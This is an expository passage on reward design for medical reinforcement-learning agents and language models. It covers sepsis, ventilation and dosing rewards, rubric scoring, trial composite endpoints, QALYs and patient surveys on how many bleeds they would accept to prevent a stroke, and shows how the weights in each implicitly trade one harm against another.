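The sizes of the rewards start to matter once there is a third outcome. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the example of a chemotherapy simulation that scores −60 for a patient's death and +15 for a cure. If a patient who is alive but not cured scores 0 and no other term applies, one death cancels out four cures, so the agent will accept a death only in return for more than four cures. A treatment that cures 84 patients in 100 and kills the other 16 scores 84 × 15 − 16 × 60 = 300, so the agent would choose it over leaving all 100 alive with their cancer. Whether that is right depends on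 how long the uncured patients would live, which neither number reflects. Yu and colleagues call such figures somewhat arbitrary and point out that nobody knows how changing them would alter the learned treatment.

A terminal reward can also distinguish between survivors. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a supplement that sets out the reward for an agent managing mechanical ventilation, assigns +150 when a patient goes home and +50 when a patient who came from home leaves for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. A disabling stroke could therefore lower the reward by 100 points even if the patient lives, because it often determines where the patient goes next. The supplement presents discharge destination as a substitute for better measures of quality of life.

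The same reward shows how hard it is to keep a long list of such numbers consistent. The penalty for a death in intensive care is 300 points in the first 72 hours, 200 from then until day 7, and 100 between days 7 and 28, but it rises back to 200 after day 28. An agent controlling a ventilator would therefore be trained to favor a death on day 27 over one on day 29, even though the patient lives longer in the second case.

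### Adding rewards along the way

A reward that comes only at the end is hard to learn from because the agent cannot easily tell which of many doses mattered. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survival reward is simpler and harder to misspecify than one based on the SOFA score, but because it is rare, the agent needs more data and estimates of a policy's value from old records are noisier. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers a smoothed SOFA score for sepsis because it suits a sequence of treatment decisions better than an outcome measured only at the end.

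Most designers have mixed the two. The standard mixture comes from Raghu and colleagues, who introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). The agent receives +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if not. At every earlier step it receives

r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate).

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Tanh is close to a straight line for small changes and levels off at 1 for large ones. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) sets the constants to C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2.

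Raghu and colleagues chose the form and the constants so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final outcome. They succeeded for the SOFA score, since a one-point rise lowers the reward by only 0.125, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 30. A death therefore counts as much as 240 SOFA points, ten times the whole scale.

If lactate is measured in the usual unit, millimoles per litre, a rise of 1 adds 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52, to the penalty. A 12-point rise in SOFA, which could mean three organs going from normal function to complete failure, adds about the same amount. A panel of intensive-care doctors probably would not have chosen this exchange rate, but it is easy to miss because the two constants are next to each other in the formula and apply to quantities with very different scales.

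Later work has kept the formula. In *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a team of agents that specialise in the brain, the circulation and the kidneys, and coordinate six kinds of treatment. The agents receive different information about the patient, but they all learn from this same reward, with the same three constants. None has a separate reward for the organ it treats, so if a drug improves the brain's SOFA score by one point and worsens the kidneys' by one point, the two changes cancel out in the reward.

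Other designers have used different reward values. The agent in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) receives +25 or −25 at the end and loses one point for each one-point rise in SOFA. The table adds the reward of Liu and colleagues' heparin agent and shows the relative weight that each of the three rewards implies for death and organ failure.

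| Reward | Survival | Death | Cost of a one-point SOFA rise | SOFA points that equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | +15 | −15 | 0.125 | 240 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | +25 | −25 | 1 | 50 |
| Liu and colleagues | none | −15 | 1 | 15 |

The values in the last column vary sixteenfold, although all three rewards address sepsis and use essentially the same score. At 15 points per death, a patient who leaves with a SOFA score 15 points higher than on arrival counts as badly as one who died. At 240, organ failure counts for very little compared with survival. Neither rate is obviously wrong for a patient, but the difference is far too large to be decided by picking a round number.

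In the ventilation reward, the designers deliberately vary the exchange rate by multiplying all the intermediate rewards by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 in different experiments. A step at which the patient's oxygen ratio is above 300 earns 3 points before this multiplication. With a factor of 8, about four such steps make up for the 100-point difference between going home and going to a nursing home. With a factor of 0.25, it takes about 133. The experiment is sensible, but it tests only the balance between intermediate and final rewards and leaves the rules within each group fixed. One of those rules, as printed, subtracts a point when a low oxygen ratio improves by more than 20% and adds a point when it worsens by that much, so the signs appear to be reversed.

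The discount factor also changes the exchange rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Song and Jordan, 2022) followed the AI Clinician in rewarding survival at the end and added intermediate rewards for the patient's measurements. It reported results for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.7, using records that averaged 13 four-hour steps. At the first decision in a record of that length, the final reward counts for 1.4% of its size (0.7¹²) with a discount factor of 0.7, and about 0.02% with 0.5. Early decisions in these experiments therefore depended almost entirely on the intermediate rewards, whatever weight the designers meant survival to have.

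Language-model agents are now trained with the same kind of mixed reward. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model to treat sepsis by letting it consult a simulated patient. It uses Raghu and colleagues' intermediate reward, gives +15 for survival or −15 for death at the end, and subtracts 10 points for a violation of sepsis guidelines. That penalty is a third of the 30-point gap between survival and death, so breaking a guideline raises the expected reward only if it lowers the risk of death by more than about 33 percentage points.

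To keep training stable, the researchers then divide the total by ten and limit it to between −2 and +2. A death scores −1.5, and a death with a violation would score −2.5, which the limit raises to −2. Leaving the intermediate rewards aside, a violation therefore lowers the score by 1 point if the patient lives but only half a point if the patient dies.

### Why long organ failure can cost nothing

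Rewarding the change in a score has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Write S₀ for the patient's first SOFA score, S₁ for the next, and so on up to the last one, S_T. If the reward at each step is the fall in the score, the total without discounting is

(S₀ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₂) + … + (S_{T−1} − S_T) = S₀ − S_T.

Each intermediate score appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The total therefore depends only on the patient's first and last scores.

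Suppose two patients both start with a score of 6 and finish at 4. The first has scores of 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and recovers smoothly. The second has scores of 6, 12, 12, 12, 12, 4, with several organs failing for most of the stay. The agent earns 2 points for each patient, so it gets no signal that the second course was worse, even though that patient may have spent the time on a ventilator and dialysis.

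Discounting helps a little. With discount factor γ, collecting the terms for each score gives

S₀ − (1 − γ) × (S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + … + γ^{T−2}S_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}S_T.

One SOFA point held for one step therefore lowers the return by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, so the smooth recovery has a return of 1.99 and the stormy one about 1.69. The second patient's 31 extra SOFA points, each held for one step, lowered the return by about 0.3 in total. Lowering γ would make duration matter more, but it would also shrink the value of everything that happens late in the stay, including survival.

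A simulation of severe inflammation shows how this can discourage treatment. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, the reward at each step is the fall in total damage to the simulated tissue, minus the size of the interventions. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the initial damage minus the final damage, minus the total size of the interventions. A treatment that only shortened the illness would therefore lose points for its size and gain none from the damage term. A bonus for healing partly corrects this. It starts at 1,000 and shrinks by 0.1% with every step, so healing one step sooner adds at most 1 point. Treatment that speeds recovery raises the total reward only if its penalty is smaller than the bonus it gains.

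Raghu and colleagues' formula has a different correction, a penalty of 0.025 when the score doesn't change. This only loosely fits their statement that a good reward should penalise high SOFA scores, or Tan and colleagues' description of the formula as penalising persistently high ones. The penalty is the same for a patient who stays at 2 as for one who stays at 20, and it doesn't apply if the score changes at all. Over two steps, the net penalty is 0.05 for a patient who stays at 10 but zero for one who alternates between 10 and 11.

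A more direct solution is to penalize the score itself. The 2022 sepsis reward does this by subtracting 0.1 for each SOFA point at every step, in addition to its penalty for a rise in the score. A step at a score of 15 then subtracts 1.5, and the stormy patient above gets a much lower total than the smooth one. But these penalties stop when the patient dies, so among patients who will die whatever the agent does, an early death gets a higher total than a late one. The penalty for death must be large enough to keep this from affecting patients who could be saved, and longer stays require a larger penalty.

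### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without altering what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell worked it out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it is, and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the ordinary reward at each step. Over a whole episode the discounted additions also telescope, and leave γ^TΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(first state) remains. No treatment can change the patient's first state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one stays the best. The agent gets earlier hints about whether things are going well, and the goal is still survival.

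For the SOFA score, the natural potential is the negative of the score, which adds S_t − γS_{t+1} to the reward. This is almost identical to the fall in the score, S_t − S_{t+1}, but differs in two ways. The γ in front of the next score cancels the small penalty of 1 − γ for time spent ill. And because the potential is zero at the end, the last step adds back whatever score the patient still has. The change-based reward does neither, so it keeps a small penalty for duration and a full penalty for the final score.

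Which version is better depends on what the SOFA score is for. If it is only there to help the agent learn about survival, the potential-based version is correct, and its weight doesn't change the best policy, though it can affect what an algorithm finds in limited data. If organ failure is a harm that patients would want to avoid even when they survive, potential-based shaping is the wrong tool because it gives organ failure no weight. Papers on sepsis agents often introduce the intermediate rewards as an aid to learning, then use a form that changes the goal.

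The lactate term can add reward even when a patient's lactate ends where it started. Potential-based shaping without discounting would add exactly zero in that case. Suppose that lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2 × tanh(4), or about 2.0, and each fall adds about 1.52, for a total of 6.1. The agent gains 4.1 points. On the scale of Raghu and colleagues' reward, where each percentage point of mortality subtracts 0.3, that equals a reduction in mortality of almost 14 percentage points.

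Two courses of treatment with the same start and finish can get very different scores depending on how abruptly the measurements changed. The tanh was meant to keep large swings in lactate from dominating the score. It limits the penalty for any single step, but a slow recovery still receives a separate reward at each step. An agent can hardly control lactate precisely enough to exploit this by making patients ill.

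### Gates, products and floors

With suitable weights, a weighted sum lets a reduction in one harm offset any increase in another. Some designers have looked for formulas that prevent this.

De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, use an agent to dose givinostat, an experimental drug for polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Too little of the drug leaves the counts high, and too much lowers platelets and white cells to dangerous levels. The reward is calculated at the end of each treatment cycle, usually 28 days, and has what could be called a gate, because it is 0 if platelets are below 75 or white cells below 3 (in billions per litre). Otherwise it is a weighted sum in which platelets, white cells and haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists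 of red cells) each earn up to 10 points for their value at the end of the cycle, 7 for the share of days within the target range and 5 for a stable trend. The maximum is 66.

Good results can make up for severe toxicity in a different cycle, but not in the same one. Eleven perfect cycles and one with severe toxicity earn 11 × 66 = 726 points, while twelve safe cycles at 60 points each earn 720. The gate also penalizes toxicity least when the treatment is already going badly, because the agent then has few points to lose. It gives the same score to different degrees of toxicity, so platelet counts of 74 and 10 both earn 0, although a patient with a count of 10 can bleed spontaneously.

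Agents trained for individual simulated patients brought all three counts into range in 93% of cases and caused no severe toxicity. These results can't be credited to the gate alone, because De Carlo and colleagues also limited the agent to one dose level up or down at a time and made it pause treatment after a severe toxicity. A single agent trained for the whole population had a success rate of 77%, compared with 83% for the existing clinical protocol.

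Multiplying the outcomes is a softer alternative. Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, use

r = tcp × (1 − ntcp),

where tcp is the probability that radiation controls the tumour and ntcp the probability that it damages normal tissue. The reward is highest, at 1, if control is certain and damage impossible. It falls to 0 if control is impossible or damage is certain. A certain cure with certain damage therefore scores no better than no cure at all, which few patients with lung cancer would accept.

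The exchange rate in a product changes from patient to patient. One more percentage point of tumour control adds (1 − ntcp), and one more point of damage subtracts tcp. At a damage risk of 20%, a patient with a 90% chance of control should, by this formula, accept up to 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 points of extra damage for one more point of control. With a 30% chance of control, the figure is 0.8/0.3 = 2.7. Accepting more risk when the outlook is poor makes some sense. But when control is very unlikely, the formula gives damage almost no weight, and these are the patients for whom comfort may matter most.

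Niraula and colleagues then add bonuses that outweigh the product. An agent treating lung cancer gets 1 extra point if tumour control is above 50% and damage is below 50%, or 2 extra points if control is above 70% and damage is below 17.2%. A plan with 95% control and 18% damage therefore scores 0.95 × 0.82 + 1 = 1.78, while a plan with 71% control and 17% damage scores 0.71 × 0.83 + 2 = 2.59. The agent would give up 24 percentage points of tumour control to reduce the risk of damage by one percentage point, because that reduction brings damage below the 17.2% threshold.

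For the heparin patient, the corresponding product is the chance of avoiding organ failure times the chance of avoiding a bleed times the chance of avoiding a stroke. It is 0.645 for no heparin, 0.660 for the reduced dose and 0.644 for the full dose. If the three harms were independent, this product would be the patient's chance of avoiding all of them, and the reduced dose would give the best chance. Using the formula still involves a value judgement, even though it has no visible weights, because it treats all three harms as equally bad and adds no penalty for further harms once a patient has suffered one.

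A third group of formulas has a floor, below which the reward stops falling. The reward for clotting time in heparin dosing works this way, and so does the one in Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Their agent chooses an hourly insulin dose, and its reward depends on the glucose level in milligrams per decilitre:

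- below 70: −1
- from 70 to 140: a straight line rising from −1 to +0.2
- from 140 to 180: +0.2
- from 180 to 220: a straight line falling from +0.2 to −1
- 220 or more: −1

The agent also loses 0.001 times the square of the dose, which comes to 0.1 at the maximum of 10 units.

An hour at a glucose level of 40 receives the same penalty as an hour at 225. A level of 40 can cause seizures, while 225 is common after heart surgery, so the floor of −1 sets a one-to-one exchange rate between very unequal harms. The floor also weakens the incentive to be careful with patients who are already far out of range. For a patient at 400, an insulin dose that might overshoot to 60 carries no risk of a lower glucose reward, because both levels earn −1.

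The slopes also favour a glucose of 200, which earns −0.40, over a glucose of 100, which earns −0.49, although the study defines good control as 70 to 180. Desman and colleagues aimed for the 140 to 180 range recommended for critically ill patients, and a wide safety margin above 70 makes sense when insulin can act quickly. In line with this reward, the trained agent chose lower insulin doses than doctors in the internal test cases where they disagreed most. Glucose in those cases averaged 142, and the doctors gave 5.9 units on average where the agent would have given 1.8. Blinded specialists rated the agent's doses at least as safe as those of senior intensive-care doctors, so the result seems reasonable for this group of patients, though the preference for 200 over 100 would be harder to defend elsewhere.

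### Rubric scores for language models

A designer cannot calculate a SOFA score from the text a language model produces when it answers medical questions or conducts a consultation. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain. A second language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the sum of all the positive points available.

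This is a weighted sum again, with text in place of probabilities, and good content can make up for a dangerous statement. Take an invented rubric for a question about heparin in sepsis with atrial fibrillation:

- asks about recent bleeding: +8
- explains the risk of stroke: +7
- says that the evidence for treatment is weak: +5
- gives a schedule for clotting tests: +5
- lists warning signs of a bleed: +5
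- recommends ten times the correct dose: −10

An answer that meets all six criteria, including the negative one for a dangerous dose, scores (30 − 10)/30 = 0.67. A short answer that covers the bleeding history and the stroke risk and recommends no dose scores 15/30 = 0.50. The first answer scores higher even though its dose could kill the patient. The penalty for the dangerous dose would have to exceed 15 points to reverse this order, but a single HealthBench criterion can deduct at most 10.

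People who use HealthBench as a benchmark do not have to rely on this one number. Arora and colleagues also report the score of a model's worst answer among several to the same question, which is a better guide to safety than an average. However, an agent in training receives only the one number, and from the example above it would learn that thoroughness makes up for a wrong dose.

Several groups have trained medical models on rubrics of this kind. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each medical question and sort the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls to avoid. In one version, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer satisfies divided by the total weight, so the exchange rate depends on what else is in the rubric. If avoiding a drug interaction has a weight of 1 and the total is 5, failing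 to avoid it lowers the reward by 20% of the maximum. If added criteria about style and completeness raise the total to 10, the same mistake lowers it by 10%. In another version, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. The judge can give a low rating to a well-written answer that contains a fatal error, but the exchange rate is then implicit in the judge's ratings and can't be read from a formula.

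Baichuan-M2, a medical language model also from 2025, was trained in consultations with simulated patients, using new criteria generated to fit each case. ResidencyRL deducts points for safety failures, but a deduction has the same weakness as the −10 in the heparin rubric unless it is larger than anything the agent can gain elsewhere.

The alternative is a veto, where failing one critical criterion cancels the points for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a general-purpose language model. A veto on dangerous doses in the heparin rubric would reduce the first answer's score from 0.67 to 0 and leave the second's at 0.50.

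A veto works like the gate in the givinostat reward. It also ignores degree, so an answer with one dangerous statement earns as much as an answer with five. A veto depends heavily on the judge, and it does nothing if the judge misses a wrong dose. If the judge often flags safe advice as dangerous, the safest way for the agent to earn points is to avoid specific advice, because an answer without a dose can't be flagged for a wrong one. The points for useful content have to be high enough to make giving a correct dose worth the risk of a false alarm, so choosing them again means setting an exchange rate.

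## Weights taken from trials, patients and clinicians

Medical researchers had to weigh harms against each other long before anyone trained an agent to treat patients. They normally choose one main outcome before a clinical trial begins, so those testing an anticoagulant must decide how to combine bleeds, clots and deaths into a single measure. Health economists face the same problem when they compare treatments for different diseases. A designer can borrow weights from this work, but the assumptions behind them are easy to miss once the weights are in a reward formula.

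### Composite endpoints and the RATE trial

Many anticoagulant trials use a *composite endpoint*, which counts a patient as having an event if any harm on a list occurs. They do this mainly because strokes are rare, and a trial that counts strokes, bleeds and deaths together needs far fewer patients to detect a difference.

If the harms are independent, a composite of organ failure, major bleeding and stroke ranks the example patient's options in the same order as multiplying the chances of avoiding each harm. Both methods implicitly weight the harms equally, so a bleed that needs two units of blood counts as much as a stroke that takes away speech. A second harm in the same patient adds nothing to the composite.

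Van Minnen, Oude Lansink-Hartgring and colleagues reported the RATE heparin trial in *Standard-dose unfractionated heparin versus low-dose unfractionated heparin and low-molecular-weight heparin*, published in *The Lancet* in July 2026. The patients were on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Blood tends to clot on the machine's surfaces, so doctors give heparin.

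Seven Dutch intensive care units randomly assigned 330 adults to standard-dose heparin, low-dose heparin, or injections of low-molecular-weight heparin, a form that needs less monitoring. The main outcome was a composite of severe bleeding on ECMO, a severe clotting complication on ECMO, or death from any cause within six months. The analysis covered 320 patients.

| Outcome | Standard dose (107 patients) | Low dose (108) | Low-molecular-weight heparin (105) |
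|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 87 (81%) | 78 (72%) | 79 (75%) |
| Severe bleeding | 70 (65%) | 63 (58%) | 62 (59%) |
| Severe clotting complication | 12 (11%) | 11 (10%) | 9 (9%) |
| Death within six months | 54 (50%) | 45 (42%) | 46 (44%) |

The researchers wanted to show that the two alternatives were at most 7.5 percentage points worse than the standard dose. The share of patients with an event was 9.1 points lower with the low dose than with the standard dose (95% confidence interval, 20.3 lower to 2.1 higher) and 6.1 points lower with low-molecular-weight heparin (17.2 lower to 5.0 higher). Both alternatives met the limit, but neither result shows that the alternative was better, because both intervals include zero.

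The combined figure alone would have hidden most of the deaths. In its appraisal of the trial, Critical Care Reviews notes that 195 patients had severe bleeding and 100 of them later died. Those 100 already counted towards the composite because of the bleed, so their deaths, more than two-thirds of the 145 in the trial, did not change it. An agent penalized only for the first event would have no incentive to keep a patient alive after a bleed.

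An increase in clots could also have gone unnoticed. If another 12 patients on the low dose had developed severe clots, and all 12 had also bled, clotting complications would have more than doubled, from 11 to 23, but the composite would have stayed at 72%.

All three harms were less common with both alternatives, so the composite did not hide opposite effects. On the observed percentages, the standard dose ranks last under any positive weights. The weights affect only the choice between the two alternatives, whose results differ by a few patients. The effect of the low dose on clots remains uncertain. The interval runs from 9.3 percentage points fewer to 7.2 more, so the trial cannot rule out an increase from 11% to about 18%.

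RATE is also relevant to the clotting-time reward that designers have reused since 2016. The low-dose group had a target aPTT of about 45 to 60 seconds, and that reward gives nearly −1 at 50 seconds, so an agent trained on it would treat the low dose as a failure. Although patients on ECMO differ from other patients on heparin, the result is a reason to check a proxy's target range against outcomes before building it into a reward.

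Organ failure was not part of the RATE composite. Intensive-care trials often measure it by counting the days in a fixed period when a patient is alive without organ support. This avoids the problem with rewarding changes in the SOFA score, because every extra day of organ failure lowers the count. A patient who dies usually scores 0 or −1. That works if researchers use the numbers only to rank patients, but a designer who copied them into a reward would make death at most one day worse than surviving the whole period on a ventilator.

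Medians of such counts can also mislead. In RATE, the median number of days alive and off ECMO by day 60 was 0 with the standard dose and 39 with the low dose, but the difference was not statistically significant. Slightly more than half of the standard-dose group died within six months, so the median patient scored 0, and a modest change in mortality was enough to change the median greatly.

Some trials report bleeding separately from the main outcome. *Intermediate Dose Heparin Thromboprophylaxis among Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (2026) found that a higher preventive dose of heparin did not improve organ-support-free days or survival. Major bleeding occurred in 1.7% of patients on the higher dose and 2.1% on the standard dose. Separate reporting lets readers apply their own weights, which an agent with a single reward cannot do.

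### Net clinical benefit

Researchers who study atrial fibrillation have often used an explicit weight instead. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, defined the benefit of warfarin as

net clinical benefit = (ischaemic strokes and systemic emboli prevented per year) − 1.5 × (intracranial haemorrhages caused per year).

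An intracranial haemorrhage is a bleed inside the skull. The researchers gave it a weight of 1.5 because they judged that such a bleed usually does more damage than a clot. If warfarin prevented 12 clots and caused 2 of these bleeds per 1,000 patients each year, the net benefit would be 12 − 1.5 × 2 = 9 per 1,000, or 0.9% a year.

Singer and colleagues applied the formula to 13,559 adults with more than 66,000 person-years of follow-up. The net benefit was 0.68% a year overall (confidence interval 0.34% to 0.87%). It was close to zero for patients with the lowest stroke risk, 2.34% for those aged 85 or older and 2.48% for those with a previous stroke. The pattern was the same with weights of 1.0 and 2.0.

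*A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* shows why the weight on intracranial haemorrhage mattered so little. In its UK data, warfarin prevented 0.70 ischaemic strokes per 100 people a year and caused 0.07 intracranial haemorrhages. The net benefit was 0.63 with a weight of 1, 0.59 with 1.5 and 0.56 with 2, and it would fall to zero only at a weight of 10.

This stability arises because bleeds inside the skull are rare and the formula gives every other bleed, even a heavy one in the gut, a weight of zero. The example patient's table, by contrast, counts all major bleeds. Per 1,000 patients, the reduced dose prevents 25 strokes and causes 30 bleeds compared with no heparin. Leaving organ failure aside, the net benefit is 25 − 30w, where w is the weight of a bleed relative to a stroke, and it changes sign at w = 0.83. A designer who applied the weight of 1.5 from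 Singer and colleagues to all major bleeds would get a net harm equivalent to 20 strokes.

The choice of weight also had a large effect in a study of aspirin for people in New Zealand without cardiovascular disease. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Daily aspirin may benefit some patients without existing cardiovascular disease*, counting one cardiovascular event as equal to two major bleeds increased the share with a net benefit to 21% of women and 41% of men. Many of these people have similar risks of the two harms, so a small change in the weight can change whether aspirin gives them a net benefit.

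Researchers can also derive weights from what happens to patients after each event. According to NEJM Clinician, the investigators in the ACTIVE A trial, which compared aspirin plus clopidogrel with aspirin alone, set weights by the hazard of death after each kind of event. The hazard after a haemorrhagic stroke was three times that after an ischaemic stroke, twice the ratio that Singer and colleagues chose. These weights need no opinion survey, but weights based on mortality alone leave out years of disability, so the investigators also used a measure that combined death and disability.

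Researchers tend to reuse published weights. Friberg, Rosenqvist and Lip (2012) used a weighted net benefit of the same form for 182,678 people with atrial fibrillation in a Swedish hospital register. Reuse makes studies easier to compare but adds no evidence that the weight is right.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists express harms in a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). They give each state of health a *utility*, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. Two years at a utility of 0.5 equal one QALY.

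The utilities usually come from surveys of the public. In one method, the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health they consider as good as ten years with a given disability. An answer of eight years gives a utility of 0.8. Patients can then fill in a short questionnaire such as the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and researchers can look up the utility of their answers.

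Stroke researchers have done the same for the modified Rankin scale. The utility-weighted version in the DAWN trial of clot removal, divided by ten to fit the QALY range, is:

| Rankin grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The loss from Rankin grade 3 to grade 4, where a person can no longer walk without help, is 0.32, more than three times the loss from grade 0 to grade 1. A penalty that used the grade itself would treat the two steps as equal.

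These utilities can be used to calculate how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. Suppose a patient at grade 1 would live another ten years, and a stroke would leave them at grade 4 without shortening their life. They would lose (0.91 − 0.33) × 10 = 5.8 QALYs from the stroke and 9.1 from death, so the stroke is about 64% as bad as dying.

If 10% of major bleeds are fatal, and survivors lose 0.5 of utility for four weeks and then recover, the average loss per bleed is 0.1 × 9.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4/52, or about 0.95 QALYs. One such stroke is therefore as bad as about six bleeds.

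Almost all of the expected QALY loss from a bleed in this calculation comes from the chance that it is fatal. If 5% of bleeds were fatal instead of 10%, one stroke would equal about 12 bleeds. The rate also depends on life expectancy. For a patient with one year left, the original assumptions make one stroke equal to 4.6 bleeds. A designer who takes a weight from a QALY calculation also adopts its survival estimates, which may come from patients much healthier than those in intensive care.

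QALYs also raise an ethical problem because they give less value to the life of a person who already has a disability. Saving someone for a year earns 0.65 at Rankin grade 3 and 1 at grade 0. The Rankin utilities also give grade 5 the same value as death, so an agent that used them would receive no penalty if a bedridden patient died. Few families would accept this without discussion.

### Rankings without numerical weights

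Some trials avoid utilities by recording only which of two patients did better. To calculate the *win ratio*, researchers pair every patient on the new treatment with every patient on the other treatment. They compare each pair on the most important harm first. If only one patient had it, the other patient wins. Otherwise, they compare the pair on the next most important harm, and so on. A pair that is still level after the last harm is a tie. The win ratio is the number of wins for the new treatment divided by its number of losses.

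The method still depends on the order of the list. For the example patient, compare the full dose with no heparin, put stroke first, and assume again that the harms are independent:

| Order of importance | Wins for full dose, per 1,000 pairs | Losses | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, bleeding, organ failure | 254 | 263 | 0.96 |
| Stroke, organ failure, bleeding | 271 | 247 | 1.10 |

Swapping the second and third harms reverses the result. The harms at the top of the list also have less influence than their position suggests. In the first row, organ failure is ranked last but accounts for 179 of the 254 wins, because most pairs are tied on stroke and bleeding. How often each harm occurs therefore acts as a hidden weight.

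The *desirability of outcome ranking* (DOOR) compares treatments by patients' overall outcomes. Researchers define categories from best to worst, such as alive with no major event, alive with one, alive with two or more, and dead. They then estimate the probability that a randomly chosen patient on one treatment ended in a better category than a randomly chosen patient on the other, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means no difference.

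DOOR counts a patient who bled and then died as dead, which corrects the main fault of the RATE composite. But these categories treat a stroke and a major bleed as equally bad, because either one puts a survivor in the second category. Separating them means deciding which is worse. Both methods also ignore the size of a difference, so a win for avoiding death counts the same as a win for avoiding a transfusion.

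Comparing treatments in pairs can also cause a problem for an agent that must choose among several doses, because the results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This cannot happen in a two-arm trial, but when an algorithm must choose from 25 actions, there may be no best action.

### Asking patients and doctors

A designer can infer weights from doctors' past treatment choices, but researchers have also asked people directly. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 doctors who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. None of the patients had had a stroke or a severe bleed.

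The interviewers first described what a stroke and a severe bleed are like, using a non-fatal bleed in the gut as the typical severe bleed. They then explained that 100 untreated patients would have 12 strokes and 3 severe bleeds over two years, and that warfarin would reduce the strokes to 4. They asked whether the person would still take or recommend warfarin if it caused a certain number of extra bleeds, alternating between high and low numbers until they found the most the person would accept.

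For those 8 prevented strokes, patients accepted an average of 17.4 extra bleeds and doctors 10.3, or 2.2 and 1.3 bleeds per prevented stroke. Individual limits in both groups ranged from 1 extra bleed to 22, the highest number the interviewers tested. Since 57% of patients accepted all 22, the true average for patients was probably higher.

The answers for aspirin don't fit well with a fixed number of acceptable bleeds per prevented stroke. Doctors accepted 10.3 bleeds to prevent 8 strokes with warfarin, so at the same rate they would have accepted about 3.9 for the 3 strokes that aspirin would prevent. They accepted 6.7, or 2.2 per stroke. Patients accepted 14.7, or 4.9 per stroke. The limit of 22 could explain much of the difference for patients, because it held down their answers for warfarin more than for aspirin. It is a weaker explanation for the doctors, who gave lower answers. A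 weighted sum assumes a fixed rate, which may not match how people think.

In a commentary on the study, Tom Fahey pointed out that one person interviewed all the patients and another interviewed all the doctors, so differences between the interviewers could have affected the comparison. He also noted that patients who have had a bleed on warfarin report a lower quality of life, which suggests that people without that experience may underestimate the effect of a bleed.

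In a later study, *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015), Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues asked 96 patients and 96 doctors how many extra bleeds they would accept to prevent three strokes. The median was 10 for both patients and doctors, but patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100 and doctors' from 0 to 50. One group of patients would accept more than 35.

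Other researchers have asked patients how many bleeds they would accept to prevent one stroke. In 2014, Lahaye, Regpala and colleagues reported that patients would endure 4.4 major bleeds to prevent one stroke. They classed 42% of the patients who were willing to consider treatment as risk averse and 15% as risk tolerant. In *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* (2023), Rusin, Konieczyńska and colleagues had 167 patients in Poland, most of whom took newer anticoagulants, answer on a card numbered from 0 to 12, and the median answer was 4.

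| Study | Group | Bleeds accepted per stroke prevented | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devereaux and colleagues, warfarin | Patients | 2.2 (mean) | 0.1 to 2.75, the highest rate tested |
| Devereaux and colleagues, warfarin | Doctors | 1.3 (mean) | 0.1 to 2.75, the highest rate tested |
| Alonso-Coello and colleagues | Patients | 3.3 (median) | 0 to 33 |
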